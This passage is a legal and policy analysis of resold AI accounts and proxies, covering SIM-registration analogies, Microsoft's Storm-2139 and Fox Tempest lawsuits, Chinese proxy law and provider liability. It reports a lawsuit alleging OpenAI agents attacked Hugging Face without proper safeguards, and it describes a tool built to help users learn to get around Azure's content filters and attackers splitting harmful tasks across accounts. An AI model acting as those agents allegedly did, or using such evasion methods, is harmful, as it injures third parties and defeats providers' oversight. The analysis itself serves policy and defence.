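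Hong Kong's fraud figures don't strengthen the case for registration either. Police recorded 27,923 deception cases in 2022, 39,824 in 2023 and 44,480 in 2024. The numbers might have risen faster without registration, and many frauds begin on social media or with calls from abroad, which a local SIM rule doesn't cover. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, said in a 2016 review that there was no empirical evidence that mandatory registration directly reduces crime. Operators pay for registration, so the GSMA had an interest in that conclusion, but nobody seems to have produced a convincing study showing that it does reduce crime.

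Singapore has the most encouraging numbers. Between 2024 and 2025, scams that began with a phone call fell by 19% and those that began with a text message by 65%. MDDI takes this as a sign that its anti-scam measures and tougher enforcement have worked. Goh (2026) adds in *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* that scam cases of all kinds fell by 14.4% in the first half of 2026, to about 16,800.

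The SIM offences probably contributed to the fall in scams, but it's hard to say how much because Singapore took several other measures at the same time. Singapore already required registration, so these figures reflect the punishment of misuse rather than the introduction of registration. Officials disrupted more than 105,000 scam-related lines in 2025. Singapore had also introduced a register of text-message senders in 2023, after which scams by text fell by 70% within three months, according to Teo. That was well before the SIM offences, so text-message filtering may also explain much of the later fall in text scams. The smaller fall in phone scams is a fairer test of the new offences.

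### From phone numbers to online accounts

Scammers also want SIM cards to receive the codes that many websites text to new users to confirm their accounts. In October 2025 police from Austria, Estonia and Latvia, working with Europol, shut down a network in Latvia that supplied phone numbers for this purpose. It ran 40,000 active cards in about 1,200 SIM boxes, machines that each hold many cards. Customers rented a number through a website, received the code and opened an account under a false identity. Europol said the numbers were registered to people in more than 80 countries and that customers had used them to create more than 49 million online accounts. Investigators linked the network to more than 3,000 fraud cases in Austria and Latvia.

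That is over 1,000 accounts for each active card, although the network had surely discarded many cards over the years. A limit of 10 SIMs per person does little to restrict the number of accounts if one SIM can open accounts on hundreds of services. AI providers are among the companies that ask for a phone number at sign-up, so they learn very little about a customer from a phone check alone.

In April 2026, Singapore's High Court raised a financier's jail term to almost four years and five months. He had put S$25,000 into a syndicate that sold anonymous accounts on messaging platforms to scammers, according to The Star's *Jail term upped for Singaporean man who financed syndicate* (2026). He was convicted under laws on organised crime and money laundering. The newspaper Tabla noted that Singapore then had no offence aimed at people who supply online accounts for scams.

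Parliament changed that on September 9, 2026. Sun (2026) reports in *Online account mules face jail under new anti-scam laws* that it will be an offence to give one's personal details to create an online account for criminals, or to supply or buy such an account for crime. The maximum penalty is three years in prison, a S$10,000 fine and 12 strokes of the cane. The new offence is a closer model for AI accounts than the Singpass offence because it covers accounts with private companies.

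The law probably doesn't cover AI accounts yet. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) describes the offences as applying to "designated" online accounts, and the platforms named in news reports are Carousell, TikTok, Telegram and Meta's services. If the government can add to the list, it could extend the offences to ChatGPT or Claude accounts without creating new ones. But the law is about scams, and someone who sells a trusted-access account to a hacker harms people in a different way.

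The same law lets police order a company to disable an account for up to 30 days, with one possible extension of 30 more. Police can also order a company to restrict a particular person's use of its services for up to three years. Members of parliament worried that innocent people could be locked out of their accounts. CNA's *Anti-scam efforts* (2026) reports that the government promised a fair and swift review.

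### Who loses service and privacy

Registration most obviously harms people without identity documents. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official ID, and many more have one that doesn't satisfy a particular rule. In April 2022, Nigeria's government ordered operators to block outgoing calls on lines not linked to a national identity number, which affected more than 70 million lines at once. Some belonged to criminals and many were spares, but others were the only line of someone who had not managed to enrol. Being blocked was a serious penalty for missing a deadline, because people in Nigeria also bank and find work by phone.

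Registration also leaves a record of who owns every number. Hong Kong's rules let police get registration details without a warrant in some urgent cases, which an activist might reasonably fear more than a shopkeeper would. The reports from Mexico suggest that thieves can use the record too.

An AI provider's records could be more sensitive than a mobile operator's registration file, which links a name to a number, because the provider can link a passport to everything its owner has typed into the service.

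### What carries over to AI accounts

Limits per person would help against large pools. If every account needed a real face and each person could open only one, the proxy service that ran more than 20,000 Claude accounts at once would have had to recruit more than 20,000 people and replace them as Anthropic banned them. With a limit of ten accounts each, it would have needed about 2,000. But Singapore's experience suggests that a syndicate can recruit many people for about US$10 each.

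Such a limit would not have stopped the attack on the hospital, which needed only one account. Teo mentioned a single phone line linked to 48 reports of job scams and losses of about $1 million. Because a proxy can also split one subscription among many buyers, any cap on accounts per person would also need a cap on use per account. Each provider can count only its own accounts, as each operator does under Malaysia's rules. A limit across OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would need a shared register of who holds which accounts, which many users would find alarming.

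An easier measure to copy is Singapore's online form that lets people check which postpaid lines are in their name. An AI provider could offer the same to anyone who proves their identity, even if they aren't a customer. A villager who had let a stranger film her face could then find the account and ask the provider to close it, if she knew about the form. The provider would have to match a face or document number to its records, but it already has to do that if it enforces a limit per person.

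Dealer licensing carries over less well to AI. Phone operators rely on thousands of shops, which the government can register and punish by revoking their licences. Most AI customers buy directly from the provider or through a big cloud company, and the operators of unauthorised proxies have no licence to revoke. A public list of authorised resellers would still be useful, because buyers could no longer plausibly claim to have mistaken a proxy for an official shop.

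A duty to disconnect like Nigeria's works when the fault is on record. An AI provider could easily close every account that has skipped a required identity check. But it can only infer that someone has sold an account, and a fine for each one it missed would encourage it to close every account it had doubts about, including many that belong to honest customers. Singapore's disabling orders are a better model because police have to name the account, the suspension expires, and the owner can ask for a review. These orders depend on police knowing about the account, which they rarely will for AI.

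The biggest difference between SIM cards and AI accounts is geographical. Scammers who target people in Singapore want Singapore numbers because victims trust them, and only people who can register a card in Singapore can supply one. So caps and prosecutions there reduce a limited supply, even if the cards end up in Malaysia. A buyer of Claude access doesn't care whether the person who verified the account lives in Singapore or Sumatra. If one country jailed its account sellers, merchants could recruit in another, where the first country's police would have little power. Singapore's SIM offences cover conduct abroad only if it causes direct and reasonably foreseeable harm in Singapore, or a significant risk of it. A villager in Sumatra could hardly foresee where a stranger would use her account. Only the provider could apply the same limit to every seller, wherever they live.

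## The reseller

A merchant who pays a villager in Sumatra for an account and sells it to a stranger abroad has dealt with both of them, while the provider has met neither in person. Different kinds of resellers vary in what else they know about their buyers and in what they have promised the provider.

### Four kinds of reseller

An **authorised cloud reseller** sells another company's models with its agreement, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure. Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025), from a lawsuit against a group that abused this service, describes what Microsoft learns about customers. They must give an accurate name, location and contact details, and Microsoft decides who may use OpenAI's models. It stores prompts and answers for up to 30 days and lets authorised staff read those its monitoring system flags, though some approved customers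 can switch the monitoring off. Microsoft knows roughly as much about these customers as OpenAI knows about its own. Azure's terms also ban customers from renting or lending the service and make them responsible for their users' breaches.

An **open aggregator**, such as OpenRouter, gives developers one account for many companies' models. Qian says legitimate aggregators charge standard rates under agreements with providers. The aggregator has the buyer's account and payment details, and the provider deals mainly with the aggregator. Aggregators' agreements with providers are mostly private, so outsiders can't tell how carefully an aggregator has promised to check its customers.

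A **broker of unused credits** stands between a startup and a buyer. The startup agreed to the provider's terms, but the broker may not have. A broker who passes on a key learns nothing about how the buyer uses it. The broker who offered Lenhard $100,000 of use a day wouldn't hand over keys. He gave out the address of a server that forwarded requests, and a broker who does this can read everything the buyer sends.

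The **operator of an unauthorised API proxy** can do the same. Any promises it made to the provider are probably under an account holder's name or an invented one.

In practice these types overlap. Tech星球's *倒卖Token，隐秘的中转站生意有多暴利*, an article on the profits of token resale, reports that providers sell wholesale to authorised agents, who supply ordinary proxies at a markup. Some employees of large technology companies connect their employer's key to a private proxy and sell access through it. One proxy could therefore mix access that a provider knowingly sold with access that an employee took from work.

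Buyers can't easily tell the difference either. Lenhard found a site that offered a flat 40% off, attributed it to bulk purchasing, and published a data-protection agreement naming OpenAI and Anthropic. Lenhard thinks only a provider's top customers could get such a discount, and suspects the site gets its supply in other ways. In China Newsweek's *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026), an article on whether the easy money in proxies is ending, a proxy operator said that access costing less than a tenth of the official price generally comes from illicit sources. A reseller who is offered access at that price has reason to ask where it came from.

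### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

The best-documented lawsuit over resold AI access concerns a network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. In July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using API keys stolen from customers, at least some of them US companies, to generate prohibited images through Azure. Microsoft doesn't know exactly how the network got all of the keys, but its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says the network's members collected exposed credentials from public sources.

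The network's users described the image they wanted on a simple screen in a program called de3u. A proxy then attached a stolen key to the request, sent it to Azure and returned the result. De3u also tried to stop Azure from rewriting users' prompts and showed them when Azure had rejected one, which helped them learn how to get around the filters. Users made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

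Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. The court issued a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website their network relied on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified people in Illinois and Florida but didn't name them, and it dropped its claims against the person in Illinois to avoid complicating a possible criminal case.

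The complaint makes seven claims: computer fraud, two kinds of copyright circumvention, misuse of Microsoft's trademark, racketeering, trespass to its computers, and interference with its customers' contracts. Microsoft asked for a permanent injunction, damages and the defendants' profits. For each copyright claim, it said the law allowed $200 to $2,500 per violation for at least 2,500 violations, a total of $500,000 to $6.25 million.

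Microsoft sued buyers as well as sellers. Three of the unnamed users apparently made nothing that broke its content rules, so the claims against them rest only on their use of stolen access. A student who buys cheap Claude access through a proxy might find that alarming, though most providers would have little reason to sue one student.

Microsoft said it was preparing to refer the case to police in the US and abroad. No final judgment or resulting criminal charges seem to be public, so the allegations against the four named people remain largely untested.

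The claims also protect Microsoft, not the celebrities in the images, who would have to bring their own cases. Similarly, if OpenAI sued the reseller in the hospital case and won, the hospital would receive nothing.

### If the holder sold the login willingly

Microsoft's case is easier because the network used stolen keys, and neither Microsoft nor its customers had given it access. In the hospital case, the security tester gave the buyer access, and the table gives a rough assessment of how each of Microsoft's claims would change there.

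| Claim | Against a reseller of a login its holder sold |
|---|---|
| Computer fraud | Weaker, because the holder consented; stronger once the provider has told the reseller to stop |
| Copyright circumvention | Uncertain, because courts disagree about whether using a genuine password bypasses a protection |
| Trademark misuse | Unchanged, but relevant only if the output carries the provider's mark |
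| Racketeering | Weaker, because it depends on fraud and no customer has lost money |
| Trespass to computers | Possible, but harm is harder to show if somebody paid for the use |
| Interference with contracts | Stronger, because the reseller paid the holder to break a promise |

The computer-fraud claim depends on whose permission counts. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company used Facebook members' accounts with their consent to collect their data and send messages. A US appeals court held that breaking Facebook's terms wasn't computer fraud by itself, but that continuing to use the site after Facebook told the company to stop was. An AI provider could likewise write to a reseller and tell it to stop, if it can find an address. Banning the reseller's accounts might also count as notice, especially if the reseller replaced them straight away.

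The criminal law on trafficking has similar gaps. The ban on trafficking in passwords, which the tester might also have broken, requires an intent to defraud. It covers anyone who obtains a login in order to pass it on, so a reseller can commit the offence before finding a buyer. A separate law bans trafficking in unauthorised "access devices", which include account numbers and codes that can be used to obtain services, if the trafficker gains at least $1,000 in a year. A device is unauthorised if it is lost, stolen, expired, revoked, cancelled or obtained with intent to defraud.

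The tester's login wasn't lost, stolen, expired, revoked or cancelled, so a prosecutor would have to argue that the reseller obtained it from her in order to deceive OpenAI. As with the password ban, that argument is easier to make for an account that a recruited villager opened. Another part of the law could cover advertisements for accounts. It bans soliciting people, with intent to defraud, in order to offer them an access device without the issuer's authorisation. The device itself doesn't have to be unauthorised.

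Wire fraud is a scheme to obtain money or property by deception over electronic communications, so a case against a reseller depends on what the provider lost. The Supreme Court held in *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023) that withholding information somebody needs for a business decision doesn't deprive them of property. Showing that OpenAI lost the chance to vet the buyer may therefore not be enough. A proxy that splits a $200 plan among many people, or collects free credits under false names, is easier to prosecute because it gets expensive computing through the deception.

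The provider's contract claim is simplest when the reseller opened the accounts itself. In May 2026, a federal court in New York granted Microsoft a preliminary injunction against Fox Tempest, a service that sold a kind of verified access. Software companies digitally sign their programs so that Windows will trust them, and Microsoft checks a company's identity before providing a signature. Fox Tempest's operators used shell companies and forged government IDs to create more than 580 fraudulent accounts, according to internetcases' *Microsoft secures court order disrupting malware code-signing operation*. They then signed malware for criminals. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) says that these customers paid thousands of dollars and included Vanilla Tempest, a ransomware group that has attacked hospitals.

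The court found that Microsoft was likely to succeed on all its claims, including computer fraud and breach of contract, although nobody had stolen a customer's login. The ruling is encouraging for a provider suing merchants who lie to open accounts, but less relevant to an account opened honestly, like the tester's. It was also preliminary, and the four defendants were unidentified, so a reseller with good lawyers might do better.

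When a holder sells access willingly, the claim that best fits is interference with contract. The provider would need to prove that the reseller knew about the contract, deliberately got the holder to break it, and caused a loss. A merchant who warns buyers that Anthropic may block their accounts can hardly claim not to know the rules. The loss may be small, though, since the provider can easily prove only the price of one subscription or a few days' use.

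### Proxies under Chinese law

A proxy in China can be illegal even if the holder and the provider both agree to the resale. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* explains that China requires generative AI services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to register with local regulators. Forty-eight services registered in January and February 2026. Separate regulations on synthetic media require both the companies that run a service and those that supply its underlying technology to file, according to an overview by the law firm Han Kun. A reseller of Claude would struggle to register because Anthropic doesn't offer it in China.

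Qian says that most small proxies have ignored the rules without being punished, while larger ones take a greater risk. Enforcement seems to have tightened since. MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026) reports that a campaign beginning on April 30 covered failures to file. In June, China's intelligence agency, the Ministry of State Security, warned that some proxies sell users' data or plant malicious code. China Newsweek reports that suppliers began asking proxy operators for an internet-service licence around the same time. To get one, an operator needs a company with at least 1 million yuan (about $140,000) in registered capital.

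Regulators can use these rules to close a proxy without proving anything about its buyers, but the rules don't give a foreign hospital a claim against the proxy.

Chinese prosecutors have also brought criminal charges, but more for how a seller got access than for reselling it. IT之家's *男子用AI破解AI平台接口* (2026) describes a Shanghai man who sold image and video generation from a Chinese platform through his own website. He registered nearly 300,000 free accounts with purchased email addresses, found a non-public interface, and forged the electronic signatures that protected it. The company noticed after more than 4 million new users signed up from a single internet address. He made 34,000 yuan (about $4,800) from more than 290,000 requests. The court gave him a suspended sentence of three years and a fine of 40,000 yuan for illegally obtaining data from a computer system.

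None of that involved a willing account holder. Shao Shiwei, a criminal lawyer, told China Newsweek that defeating a foreign platform's technical checks could also count as intruding into a computer system. One operator told the magazine that he shares single accounts among dozens of people and believes this is legal because he doesn't bypass such checks. He may be wrong, but the Shanghai conviction doesn't settle the question.

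Another Shanghai operator spent 37 days in detention and expected a conviction for illegally obtaining access to models. He said he had returned his illegal gains and couldn't afford to refund his customers' deposits, so a successful prosecution can also leave buyers worse off.

### What a chip seller has to know

US export rules for AI chips raise a similar question about how much a seller must find out before a resale. Nvidia sells many of its chips through a few large distributors, which supply many more small resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia and the companies that build servers aren't responsible for what happens after a resale unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert the chips to a banned place or use.

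Knowledge here includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the authorities can infer it from a seller's deliberate avoidance of the facts. Warning signs, or "red flags", create a duty to inquire. Official examples include a customer who won't discuss what a product is for, or whose business has no need of it. Exporters also may not "self-blind" by avoiding relevant information. The standard is close to wilful blindness, but it also sets out when a seller must start asking questions.

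Under such a rule, the reseller in the hospital case would have a weak defense, because an anonymous buyer who wants a login reserved for vetted testers is obviously suspicious. If the reseller didn't ask why he needed it, a court could treat that silence as evidence of knowledge. The rule would work less well for an ordinary proxy, where anonymity and a low price are normal. It would at least discourage operators from collecting no names in order to stay ignorant. But some honest aggregators also keep few records to protect their customers' privacy, and the rule would have to allow for that.

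A chip reseller usually loses sight of the chips after the sale, whereas a proxy operator can see every request. An operator who knew nothing about a buyer at the time of sale could later learn that he was asking about a particular hospital's network. Qian describes an attacker who splits a harmful task into harmless-looking steps and sends them through different accounts. A provider would have trouble connecting the steps, but the operator could see that one customer had sent them all. A proxy operator that reviews its requests is therefore the best-informed party in the chain, while a reseller who only passes on a login knows little beyond who paid.

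The export rules also depend on a government's list of banned destinations, customers and uses. Most AI access has no such list, only the provider's terms. Avellar and Grunewald treat the regulation of cloud access under these rules as a future possibility.

Foreign resellers of chips are themselves liable because "the law follows the goods". The US Commerce Department can fine them without going to court, but a criminal case needs an indictment and usually extradition. Tracing sales abroad may also be impractical without help from the other government. Inspectors can also be deceived. Three men linked to the server maker Super Micro face charges of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme involved putting serial-number stickers on dummy servers for inspectors to find, and one defendant allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection.

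### Reaching resellers abroad

A court needs jurisdiction over the reseller before it can rule against them. Microsoft argued that the Virginia court had jurisdiction over the Storm-2139 defendants partly because they used a server in Virginia and .org and .net web addresses, which Virginia-based organisations manage. It also argued that they had enough connections to the US as a whole. A proxy with a Chinese web address and servers in Singapore would have fewer such connections, though its requests might still reach an American company's computers.

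The next problem is collecting the money a court awards. In April 2026 Spotify and several music publishers won $322 million from Anna's Archive, an illicit online library whose operators never came to court. Bloomberg Law's *Spotify, Publishers Win $322 Million From Illicit Liberian Site* (2026) says the plaintiffs are unlikely ever to receive it. Microsoft brought a suit in New York in 2023 that the defendants also ignored, and a court order published by Justia records that Microsoft was entitled to a default judgment and a permanent injunction.

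Microsoft therefore targets the equipment. Lawfare's *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies* explains that Microsoft traces the web and internet addresses an operation depends on, then asks a court for an order against them. It often does this in secret so that the operators can't act first.

The most impressive result was against Storm-1152, a group in Vietnam that created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts and sold them to criminals. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* says that seizing the group's infrastructure, together with better detection, cut fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%, but it doesn't say how much of the drop came from the seizure. Three defendants broke the first court order, and Microsoft had to get another in July 2024, according to its lawyers at Cahill (2024).

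The Fox Tempest case shows why a provider might need court action as well as its own controls. Microsoft revoked more than 200 of the group's certificates in October 2025, but the operators kept going and later moved to rented machines. After the seizure, customers complained that they couldn't get access. The operators tried to move these customers to another company's signing service, and Microsoft expects the group to rebuild.

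The effect on Storm-2139 is harder to judge. Microsoft had replaced the stolen keys by September 2024, months before it seized the website. In response to the seizure, some members posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, and others emailed the lawyers to blame each other. Microsoft sees this as evidence of deterrence, but these reactions don't show whether the members stopped selling access.

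Ordinary API proxies should recover faster than either group. One operator told China Newsweek that 2,000 to 5,000 yuan (about $280 to $700) is enough to start one, and Qian says a replacement can be running within hours of a ban. A seizure might still cost customers their deposits, which would make some of them reluctant to prepay a proxy.

Arrests do more lasting damage, but they depend on local police being willing to act. Microsoft seized 240 web addresses from a phishing service in November 2024, and an Egyptian court sentenced members of the group to two to three years in prison in February 2026. In another phishing case, Nigerian police made arrests three months after a seizure. Chinese police have also acted against proxies, but in the one conviction described here the victim was a Chinese company. Qian doubts that the Chinese government is especially motivated to stop developers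 from using American models, so a US provider shouldn't count on the same help.

Seizures can also harm the wrong company. In 2014, without warning No-IP, Microsoft took control of web addresses belonging to it, a legitimate service that some criminals used. Many of No-IP's ordinary customers lost service. The digital-rights group EFF noted that Microsoft soon admitted No-IP hadn't been involved with the criminals, and criticised Microsoft's argument that No-IP had been negligent. The same could happen to an AI aggregator, since its honest customers and a buyer planning an attack may all reach the provider through the same server.

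## When the provider is liable to victims

The hospital could win a judgment against a reseller abroad and never collect it, and the tester doesn't have $2 million. The provider has money and a known address, so it would probably be the hospital's main target even if it were the least to blame. No court seems to have decided a claim over a resold AI account. The best guides are decisions about other services and a few pending lawsuits over what people did with ChatGPT.

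### Helping a customer commit a crime

The hospital could claim that the provider aided and abetted the attacker. Three US Supreme Court decisions since 2023 have made such claims hard to win.

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a victim of an attack by the terrorist group ISIS on an Istanbul nightclub sued Facebook, Google and Twitter. They sued under a law that covers anyone who knowingly gives substantial help to a terrorist attack, arguing that the companies knew ISIS recruited and raised money on their platforms and did too little to remove the group. The court ruled for the companies because they had treated ISIS like any other user and had not encouraged the attack. It knew of no general duty to cut off customers who use a communication service for crime, but accepted that such a duty might exist in some situations.

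In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico*, Mexico accused seven American gun makers of supplying dealers they knew were selling to cartel traffickers. The makers sold to independent distributors, who then supplied the dealers. The U.S. Supreme Court (2025) had little doubt that the makers knew of some illegal sales, but said Mexico hadn't plausibly alleged that they knew which dealers were responsible.

The court contrasted this with a 1943 case, *Direct Sales*, in which it upheld a mail-order pharmacy's conviction. The pharmacy was selling one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month, when an average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. It gave him discounts on his largest orders and pressed him to buy more, although the federal narcotics bureau had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it.

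The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) is the closest of the three to an AI provider's situation. Over about two years, record companies sent Cox, an internet provider with some 6 million subscribers, 163,148 notices linking its customers' connections to music piracy. Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. The Supreme Court threw out the finding behind that award, holding that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way, and that knowing about infringement and failing to act isn't enough. Copyright owners can prove that intent by showing either that the provider encouraged infringement or that its service has no significant lawful use.

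None of these decisions would control the hospital's case. They interpreted laws on terrorism, guns and copyright, while the hospital would probably sue under a state's common law. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson cautioned in *Twitter* that the general principles the court relied on don't necessarily carry over to other contexts. But state judges often find the Supreme Court's reasoning persuasive, and the law firm Knobbe Martens thinks *Cox* could affect generative AI services.

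If the buyer had used an ordinary account, the provider should win this claim easily, because it sells a lawful service to everyone on the same terms. The claim is harder to defend when the buyer used a trusted-access account. The court in *Twitter* noted that the platforms did "little to no front-end screening", and it left open whether a company could be liable for providing a routine service in an unusual way or selling "dangerous wares". A programme that selects its members and loosens the safeguards for them arguably does both.

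The hospital would still have to show that the provider knowingly helped the attacker, even though the provider had selected the tester. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result in *Cox* but would have left more room for liability. She thought the record companies' case failed because Cox knew which connection someone had used for piracy, but not who had used it. An identity check seems to fill that gap unless access is resold, in which case the provider has the tester's name instead of the attacker's.

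The provider would face a greater risk of liability if its staff had learned about the buyer and his plan and left the account open. In Sotomayor's example, someone who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it could be liable without wanting anyone shot. The majority in *Smith & Wesson* doubted, however, that selling to a known lawbreaker on ordinary terms could ever be enough. The provider would look much more like the pharmacy in *Direct Sales* if police had warned it that a proxy operator served hackers and it then gave that operator volume discounts.

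The hospital has little recourse against the provider under the federal hacking law. The law lets victims sue, but expressly not for the negligent design of software. According to Techdirt, a federal appeals court ruled in August 2026 that under this law a person does the "accessing", not an AI agent. If the buyer told an AI agent to break into the hospital's systems, that person is most obviously the buyer, not the company behind the agent.

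A lawsuit over agents that OpenAI was running itself shouldn't change this much, because the case isn't about a customer's misuse. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that a public interest law group wants to hold the company responsible for its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The group alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is unsettled.

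### Carelessness, with a criminal in between

To win a negligence claim, the hospital has to show that the provider owed it a duty of care and was careless, that the carelessness caused the loss, and that the law compensates that kind of loss. The hospital doesn't have to prove that the provider knew about the attack.

Duty may be the hardest of these. American law generally doesn't require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime unless they have a special relationship with the criminal or the victim. OpenAI is relying on this rule in lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, in which a ChatGPT user killed eight people. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that victims and their relatives accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. OpenAI replied that it doesn't have the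 duty a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person. It also said ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times.

OpenAI makes a similar argument about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's position that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. A ruling on either argument would be the closest thing yet to a precedent for the hospital. The hospital might have a better case on one point, because an attacker who asks a model about a particular network has usually identified the victim. But a model can process that request without any employee reading it, and courts haven't settled whether that counts as the company knowing.

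If the court did find a duty, the provider would argue that the buyer's crime, not its own carelessness, caused the loss. But under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a crime doesn't excuse a careless defendant if the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. For example, a hotel that hands a guest's room key to a stranger can still be liable if the stranger steals from the guest. Providers vet people for cyber programmes because they expect criminals to want the same tools, and they ban members from selling access because they expect some to try.

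Lawyers also expect many claims over AI hacking to depend on whether the company could have foreseen the harm, according to 정's (2026) article on AI lawsuits, *美, 해킹 등 AI 사고 소송 활발...사전 예측 여부 관건*, which cites the New York Times. A company that knew about a risk and did nothing is easier to sue than one whose model did something nobody expected. Resale is a known risk, so the argument would be mostly about whether the provider did enough to address it.

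The hospital must also show that, more likely than not, the attack would have failed without the resold account. If its own expert thought the buyer would have had a 60% chance of breaking in with an ordinary model, the claim would fail, no matter how careless the provider had been.

Even a careless provider that caused the attack might not have to pay the full $2 million. Courts in many states don't allow negligence claims for financial losses, such as cancelled appointments or overtime for IT staff, unless the defendant also caused injury or property damage. Courts disagree about whether corrupted data counts as property damage. A patient whose emergency treatment was delayed would not face this limit, but would have to prove that the delay made the injury worse.

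A victim may have more success asking a court to shut off an account than asking for money. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge kept an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account blocked at his ex-girlfriend's request and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs. She said he had used ChatGPT to write false clinical reports about her and sent them to her family and colleagues. Her lawyer, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, said the judge had done in less than one business day "what OpenAI refused to do for months". A hospital under attack could ask for a similar order if it knew which company's model the attacker was using.

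### Giving the tool to the wrong person

Negligent entrustment is a negligence claim that doesn't require a special relationship. It applies when someone supplies a dangerous thing to a person they know, or have reason to know, is likely to misuse it. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk friend.

The closest precedent may be a gun sale. In 2009 an 18-year-old in Milwaukee, too young to buy a handgun, got a 21-year-old to buy one for him at a shop called Badger Guns, and later shot two police officers with it. The buyer was a "straw purchaser", someone who passes the background check and then hands the gun to a person who couldn't. The tester in the hospital case plays much the same role. In 2015 a jury found that the shop was negligent and awarded the officers nearly $6 million. Congress has protected gun sellers from most lawsuits over criminals' use of their guns, but not from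 claims of negligent entrustment.

The verdict depended on the younger man having helped choose the gun in front of the clerk. An AI provider does not see a second person with the tester when it approves her, and from what it knows at the time, she is exactly the kind of person the programme is for.

But a provider keeps more control than a gun shop does. It supplies access every time the account makes a request, and can withdraw it within seconds. The hospital could argue that the provider entrusted the tool again each day it left the account open, so what it knew on the day of the attack matters more than what it knew at enrolment. This argument is sensible, but courts might reject it because negligent entrustment developed around physical objects, and some judges may not extend it to an online service. The doctrine also usually concerns physical harm, so a hospital that lost only money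 might fail on this claim too.

Negligent entrustment fits the tester better. She chose to give the login to someone she knew nothing about.

### Is an AI model a product?

Product liability would let the hospital sue over a defective design without proving ordinary negligence. The defect might be that the provider gave an account restricted capabilities but had no way to detect that a different person was using it.

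Product liability law traditionally covers products, not services. National Law Review reports that in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit against the company behind Character.AI, the court treated the chatbot as a product because the allegations concerned specific design features. OpenAI has described ChatGPT in other litigation as a "software based service", and if a court agreed, the product claims would fail. The limits on recovering purely financial loss also apply, so product liability is more promising for an injured patient than for the hospital.

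### Section 230 and code that a model writes

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Reason gives the example that if a Facebook user defames someone, the user is responsible and Meta is not. An AI provider might hope for the same protection when a customer uses its model to attack a hospital.

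A provider will have difficulty claiming immunity under Section 230 when its model wrote the code. A company loses that protection for material it helped to create, and Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote the law, believes this rules out immunity for generative AI. The Daily Journal points to a case against the housing website Roommates.com, which lost its immunity by making users disclose protected characteristics through a drop-down menu. If a menu contributed too much to what users posted, a model that writes an entire program surely does too.

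A provider could argue that the model only responds to the buyer's prompts and draws on text that other people wrote. Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* reports that the plaintiffs in the Florida State case reject this, arguing that ChatGPT performs tasks for its users instead of passively storing information, and that OpenAI is responsible for developing ChatGPT's output.

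Courts haven't settled whether Section 230 immunity covers generative AI. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, notes that a federal court in California let the social network X keep its immunity when it used generative AI to moderate posts. In two cases against Meta, in 2024 and 2026, the same court thought that using AI to rewrite or enhance advertisements might fall outside the immunity. Fortune (2025) reports that Character.AI didn't use Section 230 as a defence in a case over its chatbot, which suggests that its lawyers thought the argument was weak. A 2023 bill from Senator Josh Hawley would have excluded generative AI from the immunity.

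The hospital could also avoid Section 230 by basing its claim on how the provider managed the account rather than on the code. In April 2026 Massachusetts' highest court rejected Meta's Section 230 defence in a case about features that allegedly harm children, as Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* explains. An older federal appeals ruling, *Doe v. MySpace* (2008), favours providers. The court held that Section 230 barred a claim that the site should have checked users' ages, because the harm came from messages that its users had exchanged. The hospital can distinguish that case if the harmful material came from the provider's own model, but a provider that only stored the buyer's files would have a better defence.

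Providers have also argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers as speech. The widow of a man killed at Florida State told a federal court that OpenAI can't use free speech to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The providers' argument should be even weaker for working attack code, since the Constitution doesn't generally protect words that are part of committing a crime.

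### If the hospital is in Europe

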